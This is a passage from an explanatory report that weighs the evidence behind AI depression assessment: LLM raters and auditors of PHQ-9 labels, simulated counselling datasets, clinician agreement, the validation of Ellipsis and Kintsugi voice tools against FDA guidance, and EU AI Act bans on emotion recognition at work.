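A larger limitation is that Lin tested only open models of modest size, because the licence for the interviews required processing on a local computer. Lin also had the models answer without reasoning first. Today's leading models might well disagree less. Larger models in the study ranked people better, but the largest, gpt-oss 20B, still flagged anywhere from 0% to 46% of participants depending on how Lin used it.

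### When a model contradicts a questionnaire

The company Slingshot AI reversed Lin's approach and used a language model to check the questionnaire. Its study, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, used data from 3,953 people who completed a PHQ-9 before their first conversation with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. The team trained a model on most of these users to predict the score from the first week of conversation. On the 422 users held back for testing, its predictions were off by 3.98 points on average and had an AUC of 0.88 at the cut-off of 10.

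The team gave 750 transcripts and each user's answers to Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, to see how far faulty answers might explain the errors. They asked the model for the strongest evidence on both sides and a verdict of supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Opus judged that 76 transcripts (10.1%) contradicted the score.

| PHQ-9 score | Transcripts | Contradicted | Same answer to all nine questions |
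|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 51 | 17 (33.3%) | 25.5% |
| 5–9 | 180 | 37 (20.6%) | 6.1% |
| 10–14 | 178 | 5 (2.8%) | 0.0% |
| 15–19 | 167 | 4 (2.4%) | 3.6% |
| 20–27 | 174 | 13 (7.5%) | 13.2% |

Most of the contradictions involve low scores. These scores are also over-represented in the audit, which the paper describes as a random sample. People scoring 0 to 4 supplied 6.8% of the transcripts but make up 3.2% of all users. If the rates in the table apply to all users, about 8% would have a contradicted score.

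Some of these users probably filled in the form carelessly, which is a good reason to trust their transcripts instead. Thirteen of the 51 lowest scorers answered "not at all" to every question. This is odd for people seeking help from a mental health chatbot, though someone with no symptoms would truthfully give the same answers.

In other cases, both could be right. The PHQ-9 covers the two weeks before someone answers it, but the conversations took place in the week afterwards. A person could score 3 on Monday, lose their job on Wednesday and sound desperate by Friday. People also tend to tell such a chatbot about their troubles and leave out what is going well, so a transcript can make a mild problem look severe. This might be one reason so many low scores seemed wrong.

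In the audit, Opus could see the score before it judged the transcript, which may have made it more likely to accept the score or, because its task was to audit, to look for faults. The paper reports no check of Opus's verdicts by clinicians and does not say how many transcripts were unverifiable. Changing the instruction might have changed the percentage, as it did with Lin's much weaker models. Slingshot employees wrote the paper, and they own shares in the company and have a commercial interest in replacing questionnaires.

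Faulty answers also cannot explain most of the prediction model's errors at the bottom of the scale. Even if a third of the lowest scores were wrong, a good model should have placed about 19 of the 29 lowest scorers in the test group correctly, but this model placed only one. More likely, its training data contained few low scores, which pulled its predictions towards the average.

Without further evidence, the questionnaire is the safer label for overall severity, because it covers all nine symptoms for everyone and the person answering knows things that never come up in conversation. A specific contradiction between the conversation and the questionnaire is a good reason to ask that person again. The 10.1% is best read as the rate at which one model found a conflict, which could be higher or lower than the rate of wrong scores.

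Researchers could test Opus with little effort by planting errors. They would attach another user's very different answers to some transcripts, then count how many of the swaps Opus caught and how often it objected to genuine scores that users had confirmed when asked again. To learn whether the questionnaire or Opus is right about depression, researchers would need clinicians who had seen neither the score nor the transcript to interview users within days of the questionnaire. The interviews should include users whose scores Opus accepted, because interviewing only the 76 whose scores it contradicted would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

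### Simulated clients who agree with themselves

Counselling transcripts with a depression score for every session are scarce and private, so some researchers generate them. *LongCounsel-8* contains 7,749 simulated courses of treatment, each with five sessions. For each course, the researchers combined a client's background from a real counselling case with a series of five depression scores from a different real person. They matched each score to a survey response with the same total and used that response to set the severity of each of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms. One language model then played the client, following cues for expressing those symptoms, while another played the counsellor. After each session, the simulated client filled in a PHQ-8.

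These self-reports differed from the preset totals by only 0.29 to 0.54 points on average. This agreement shows that the simulator followed its instructions, because the same cues shaped both the conversation and the answers. It is not evidence for the questionnaire, as it would be in a study of real people. If the cues make a depressed client speak in a way that real depressed people rarely do, the dialogue and the self-report will still match. A model trained on this data could score well by learning how the simulator portrays depression.

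The check on realism has a similar limit, because the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4. It correctly distinguished excerpts of real counselling from simulated ones 69% to 74% of the time for the two larger datasets, and 83% of the time for two older collections of synthetic dialogue. The new dialogues are evidently harder for GPT-5.4 to recognise as simulated, but experienced counsellors might notice different things.

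Preset scores are still useful for testing whether a method can track change, because the researchers know exactly when each change occurred. None of the five existing methods tested estimated changes between sessions better than assuming that nothing had changed. In the main comparison, assuming no change gave an average error of 2.48 points, compared with 2.71 for the best method. The methods also detected at most 40% of the times a client's score crossed the cut-off of 10. These failures are more informative than successes would be, because real clients are likely to express their symptoms less tidily than simulated ones. To avoid this circularity, researchers would need clinicians to rate the dialogues without seeing the cues, or real clients to supply both the conversation and the score.

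### How often clinicians agree about chatbot replies

If clinicians often disagree with one another, a model's disagreement with one of them is weaker evidence that the model is wrong. The best-known recent figures on clinician agreement concern the quality of a chatbot's replies, not whether the user is depressed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental health situations and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

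This is raw agreement, so its meaning depends on how many replies the clinicians judged undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each clinician judged half of them undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if each judged a fifth undesirable. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives no new agreement figure. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presents an open benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts, for testing replies in everyday conversations as well as emergencies.

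Other studies found both better and worse agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists scored 360 replies using a shared rubric. Their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, were only 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Like Lin's models, they also differed by consistent offsets, which reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. By contrast, three clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations for *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. Both groups used written criteria, so a rubric does not guarantee agreement.

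### The case for model raters

Models can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another. In the same study of suicide risk, a model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. A consensus is easier to match than one person's ratings because it contains less random error, so this score does not show that the model is better than a clinician.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) allows a fairer comparison between a model and clinicians. In the study, 27 clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41, while a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with an individual clinician's. If the clinicians' disagreements were random, the highest correlation any measure could have with an individual clinician's ratings is √0.41, or 0.64. The model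 therefore captured much of what the clinicians' ratings had in common.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four models with human experts across 70,000 ratings of replies. The models rated guidance and informativeness reliably but were less reliable on empathy, safety and relevance, and they gave higher scores than the experts did. None of these studies shows that a model can judge depression in a person as well as a clinician can, and Lin had no clinicians rate the interviews.

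Consistency is an advantage of language models as long as the setup stays the same. When Lin repeated 500 ratings with the same software, one decision changed. Running the same model in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions, so a patient's score could appear to improve because the clinic had installed an update. Consistent ratings are also not necessarily accurate. Most of Lin's raters gave answers that were consistent with each other across the eight symptoms, but the degree of consistency was unrelated to a rater's AUC. Raters whose scores changed little when the instructions changed tended to be more accurate, so varying the instructions is an easy way for researchers to identify raters that may be unreliable.

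Such tests are possible because language models can produce many ratings at low cost. Lin ran 880 model raters on a local workstation, and each scored 189 people, for a total of 166,320 ratings. A clinician who took ten minutes per interview would need about 27,700 hours to produce as many. But a questionnaire is often cheaper than a model. Lin found that adding the models' ratings to 40 completed questionnaires did not give a more precise estimate of how many people in the group would screen positive.

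Another strength of language models is that outsiders can read, criticise and rerun their written instructions, whereas they can't inspect a human annotator's private assumptions in this way. One of the prompts Slingshot published appears to contain a mistake. It describes its example scores to Claude Opus 4.6 as "clinician-verified", but the paper describes only users' self-reported scores.

Using that prompt, Opus labelled 521 people who had not completed the PHQ-9, and the team's own model labelled another 1,892. Adding both sets to the training data reduced the average error, with each severity band counted equally, from 4.67 points to 4.26. This is good evidence that the added labels helped, because the team measured the error on people who had completed the PHQ-9 themselves. If Opus had labelled the test group too, a model could have scored better by reproducing Opus's mistakes.

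## Voice screening products and the labels behind their accuracy claims

Two US companies, Ellipsis Health and Kintsugi, have tested voice-based depression tools on far more people than the clinical speech corpora contain. Both used PHQ scores as labels. Whether these scores can support a product's accuracy claim depends on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a reference standard for medical devices.

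### What the FDA asks of a reference standard

Under the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which is final but not legally binding, doctors, laboratories and regulators determine through their opinion and practice which method counts as the reference standard, and that method must not use the new test's result.

When developers compare a test with anything less than a reference standard, the FDA recommends that they report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". The arithmetic is the same, but the recommended terms describe agreement rather than accuracy, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

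A company could reply that its target is a positive screen, not a diagnosis. The guidance allows any identifiable condition that should prompt clinical action as a target, and a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more arguably qualifies. The questionnaire would then be the right standard by definition. But the company would have to describe its product as a predictor of questionnaire scores, which is harder to sell to a clinic that can give patients the questionnaire itself.

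### Ellipsis Health: an insurer's recorded calls

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested Ellipsis's model on calls between case managers and members of health plans run by Highmark Health, a large US insurer. The case managers read the PHQ-9 aloud during each call. The researchers left out the question on suicidal thoughts and used the total of the other eight, the PHQ-8 score, as the label.

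The analysis covered 2,007 calls from 2019 to 2023, each with a different adult. On 82% of the calls, the case manager was a licensed mental health professional. The September 2026 review of voice screening excluded self-report unless a clinician had administered the scale, so it might have accepted most of these labels.

Ellipsis adjusted its model on 1,336 calls and tested it on the other 671. Highmark withheld the scores for the test calls until Ellipsis had reported its predictions, a safeguard that few studies in this field have. The predictions missed the PHQ-8 total by 4.06 points on average. If the scores were normally distributed, guessing the average score for everyone would miss by about 4.8 points on average.

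At the cut-off of 10, the AUC was 0.81. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.72 at the classification threshold that makes them equal. Finding that threshold requires the test labels, so a threshold fixed in advance could give a less balanced result. In the test set, 56% of people scored 10 or more, far above the share in the general population.

Taking the label from the same call creates two risks. The first is that some questionnaire answers may have remained in the data. Karlin and colleagues cut the questionnaire out of the transcripts and covered it with white noise in the audio, but they acknowledge that software errors in separating the speakers affected this step. The second is that the text model read both sides of the conversation. A case manager who has just heard answers adding up to 18 might offer a referral to therapy, and a model could use that offer as a shortcut, much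 as models used Ellie's follow-up questions in DAIC-WOZ.

The table gives test results by group. A concordance correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and errors in average level or spread lower it. Social vulnerability is an index of factors such as poverty and crowded housing in the person's postal area.

| Group | People | Concordance correlation | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 671 | 0.54 | 4.06 |
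| Aged 39 or under | 183 | 0.57 | 3.93 |
| Aged 40–64 | 344 | 0.47 | 4.32 |
| Aged 65 or over | 144 | 0.61 | 3.62 |
| Women | 462 | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Men | 207 | 0.54 | 4.29 |
| Mental health calls | 561 | 0.55 | 4.00 |
| Other medical calls | 110 | 0.46 | 4.40 |
| Social vulnerability 1 (lowest) | 150 | 0.61 | 3.83 |
| Social vulnerability 2 | 306 | 0.54 | 4.04 |
| Social vulnerability 3 | 162 | 0.47 | 4.18 |
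| Social vulnerability 4 (highest) | 51 | 0.44 | 4.57 |

Karlin and colleagues conclude that performance was consistent across groups and attribute most of the low values to small samples. But a small sample makes an estimate noisier without biasing it downward, and one of the lowest values belongs to the largest age group. Agreement also fell with each increase in social vulnerability. The figure for the most vulnerable group comes from only 51 people, but that group also had the lowest value in the development calls.

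The paper also reports an AUC of 0.81 and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.72 for all eleven groups, identical to the overall results. Real results would vary, especially in a group of 51, so someone probably copied the overall figures into each column. The repeated figures are not evidence of equal accuracy. The paper uses the same AUC to support its claim that performance on medical calls was comparable, although the concordance correlation for those calls was only 0.46.

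### Forty-two calls that therapists rated again

Karlin and colleagues suspected that some members had under-reported or exaggerated their symptoms. They asked licensed therapists to rate recordings of 42 calls on which the model and the questionnaire differed by at least two severity categories. The recordings left out the questionnaire section. The therapists' ratings matched the model's category twice as often as the questionnaire's.

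It is unclear how the team arrived at 42 calls. The paper gives the number of calls searched as 2,007 in one place and 1,336 in another. If the errors were normally distributed, an average error of four points would mean that roughly 300 of 2,007 calls were that far apart.

The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to estimate accuracy, because nobody checks the cases on which the two methods agree. If the tiebreaker is not a reference standard, the FDA expects the practice to yield "little or no useable information". The therapists also heard the conversation the model had analysed, so they could easily make the same errors.

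The scoring rule probably favoured the model as well. Therapists used four categories, and their rating counted as a match if it was within one category of the model's prediction or the questionnaire result. A prediction of "moderate" therefore matches three of the four possible ratings, while a questionnaire result of "none" matches only two. The model underrated people with severe scores, so it tended to avoid the top of the scale.

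In the sounder design that the guidance describes, researchers would apply the reference standard to every case where the methods disagree and to a random sample of cases where they agree, then use formulas that account for the sampling. For Ellipsis, this would mean diagnostic interviews with a few hundred members soon after their calls.

The authors are affiliated with Highmark, Ellipsis and Johns Hopkins University. Ellipsis processed and analysed all the recordings after Highmark delivered them. Both companies had an interest in interpreting the 42 calls favourably, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

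### Kintsugi: 25 seconds about someone's day

Kintsugi's tool analyses the sound of a voice and ignores the words. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, spent at least 25 seconds answering "How was your day?" and received five dollars. The label was a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more.

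Of 85,530 people who enrolled, 14,898 passed the eligibility and sound-quality checks. The team trained the model on 10,442 of them and evaluated it on the other 4,456, reporting a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. The team describes no third group for a final test and seems to have tuned the model on the same 4,456 people, which would make these figures slightly too high.

They also leave out 920 people (21%) for whom the tool gave no verdict and recommended further evaluation. The FDA advises against dropping uncertain results and suggests calculating twice, counting them once as positive and once as negative. Mazur and colleagues do not give the questionnaire scores of these 920 people. If 46% of them screened positive, as in the rest of the group, the results would be as follows.

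| Uncertain results | Agreement on positive screens | Agreement on negative screens |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
| Counted as positive | 77% | 58% |
| Counted as negative | 57% | 79% |

The second row is closest to the intended use, because a clinician would have to follow up with anyone who has an uncertain result. On these assumptions, 42% of people who score below 10 would still need a formal screen.

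The tool found 74% of the women who screened positive but only 59% of the men. Its specificity was higher for men (84%) than for women (69%). Sensitivity and specificity add up to 143% for each sex, which suggests that the model separates people who screened positive from those who screened negative about equally well in both sexes but gives men lower scores overall. Mazur and colleagues raise the possibility that it associates masculine voices with less depression. Separate thresholds for men and women might remove most of the gap.

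The positive predictive value of 69% also depends on the unusually high share of volunteers who screened positive. If 10% of people screened positive, only about 23% of those the tool flagged would have a positive screen. The label errors described earlier make this figure uncertain as an estimate for diagnosed depression.

Three of the five authors were Kintsugi employees who held shares in the company and had helped develop the tool. The company controlled the data and the decision to submit the paper. The two authors from the University of Arkansas reported no conflicts of interest.

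### Kintsugi's move from questionnaires to interviews

To sell the tool as a medical device, Kintsugi prepared an application under the FDA's De Novo pathway, which is for devices with no existing equivalent. Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, slides for an FDA advisory committee, lists four meetings with the agency between 2022 and 2025. Ground truth was on the agenda of the first two, and the third covered how to settle disputed diagnoses in the main trial.

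The company then changed its label. Participants in a pilot study completed the PHQ-9 and had a semi-structured SCID-5 interview with a clinical psychologist, according to Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*. The main trial compared the tool with clinicians' SCID-5 diagnoses, according to its DecenTrialz listing. BiotechHunter's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* gives a target of 1,000 participants and a completion date of 30 November 2025.

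Founder Grace Chang presented the slides on 6 November, more than three weeks before that date. The slides describe the tool as already "validated" against the SCID-5 in its De Novo submission but contain no trial results. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls the submission "upcoming".

The slides also include an argument against demanding perfect agreement with the interview. This is fair in principle, since a voice test can hardly match an interview better than a second interview would. The slides list a kappa of 0.28 for the SCID-5 and link it to a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. But the 0.28 comes from the DSM-5 field trials, which used less structured interviews. An earlier version of the SCID reached a kappa of 0.61 with a second interviewer.

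The difference affects the standard a tool should meet. If about 11% of people have depression, a test with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity has a kappa of 0.28 against the interview. Both would have to be about 90% for a kappa of 0.61.

Kintsugi never completed its application, so the FDA neither cleared nor rejected the tool. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics wrote in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (February 2026) that the company had just shut down without filing the application. Hart (2026), in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting to make its final submission, and that government shutdowns had added to the delay. Readers of Chang's farewell letter, *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter*, could easily miss that the tool was never cleared, because the letter says the company "navigated the rigorous path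 of FDA De Novo Clearance".

Kintsugi released most of its technology for anyone to use. AlphaNeural's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, a copy of the released model's description, calls the model "clinical-grade" and cites the 2025 study, but notes that the study tested a predecessor. The published sensitivity and specificity therefore do not establish the accuracy of the released version.

### UTHealth Houston: psychiatrists' ratings of actors

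In September 2026, the Polish news site GeekWeek reported in *AI coraz lepiej radzi sobie z psychiatrią* that an AI system could assess a patient's mental state as well as a psychiatrist. Researchers at UTHealth Houston and Yale had described the system in a Nature Portfolio journal. According to GeekWeek, they combined Qwen3-Omni, an existing AI model, with their own software to analyse words, tone of voice and behaviour on video.

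The people in the videos were standardised patients acting out scripted cases, including schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and bipolar disorder. The researchers compared the system's ratings with those of psychiatrist teams from the two universities on ten aspects of mental state, including mood, speech, delusions and suicidal thoughts. The system made mistakes on some, such as appearance and subtle movements, but its overall diagnostic assessment was close to the psychiatrists'.

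Scripted cases let researchers check both the system and the psychiatrists against the condition each actor was meant to portray. But actors may show symptoms more clearly than patients do, or show the ones an audience expects. The system and the psychiatrists could therefore agree closely about actors even if real patients behave differently. GeekWeek does not list depression among the simulated conditions, so its report offers no direct evidence that the system can detect it.

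### The evidence and the public claims

The publicity for Kintsugi's tool went further than its study. A profile by HLTH, a health industry conference, states that the company "detects clinical depression and anxiety". Medical Economics (2025) reported that the tool identified depression in 71% of patients who had it. The study's participants were volunteers from social media, and nobody had assessed them for depression.

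| System | Claim the evidence supports | Claim made in public | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis | On an insurer's calls, it agrees with 72% of positive and 72% of negative PHQ-8 screens | Strong support for "detecting and measuring depression in real-world practice" (Karlin and colleagues) | Partial: the calls were real, but the label was a questionnaire score |
| Kintsugi | When it gives a verdict, it agrees with 71% of positive and 74% of negative PHQ-9 screens | "Detects clinical depression and anxiety" (HLTH) | No: the study included neither diagnoses nor an anxiety measure |
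| UTHealth | It rates actors' portrayals much as teams of psychiatrists do | It assesses patients at a psychiatrist's level (GeekWeek) | No: the people assessed were actors |

Both company papers contain more careful statements. Karlin and colleagues describe their tool as an aid to initial assessment and triage, and Mazur and colleagues write that a clinical interview remains the reference standard. A buyer who reads only a headline or company profile would miss these limits.

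### European limits on use at work and in schools

Hart notes that employers or insurers could misuse Kintsugi's released model. Chang considers this unlikely because the organisations most tempted to misuse it face the highest barriers. In the European Union, one barrier for employers is the AI Act, which has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and education since 2 February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that Article 5(1)(f) makes exceptions only for medical and safety reasons.

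The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect, and interpreted the medical exception narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a system intended to detect burnout or depression at work or in education does not qualify. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* reports that general monitoring of workers' stress is not allowed on health or safety grounds either.

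Unlike the FDA's guidance, the ban applies regardless of how well a system performs against a reference standard, so an employer could not avoid it by replacing PHQ-9 labels with psychiatrists' diagnoses. The EU's separate rules on medical devices cover evidence that a medical product works.

Whether the ban applies also depends on whose data a system analyses and what kind of data it is. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists systems that infer emotions from written text, without biometric data, as outside the ban. Call centres may also analyse customers' voices for emotion, but not employees' voices. An insurer that used a model like Ellipsis's on its members would therefore probably fall outside the ban, although other laws could still apply. Using the same model on its case managers would probably break the ban.

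The label can also affect whether a system is banned. The guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, so the ban does not cover a system that detects it in pilots to prevent accidents. Developers could use the same heart-rate recordings to train one model on tiredness ratings and another on stress ratings. In the Dutch student study, a smartwatch's scores were only weakly related to either kind of rating. An employer who called such a system a fatigue detector would need evidence that it measures fatigue and not stress.
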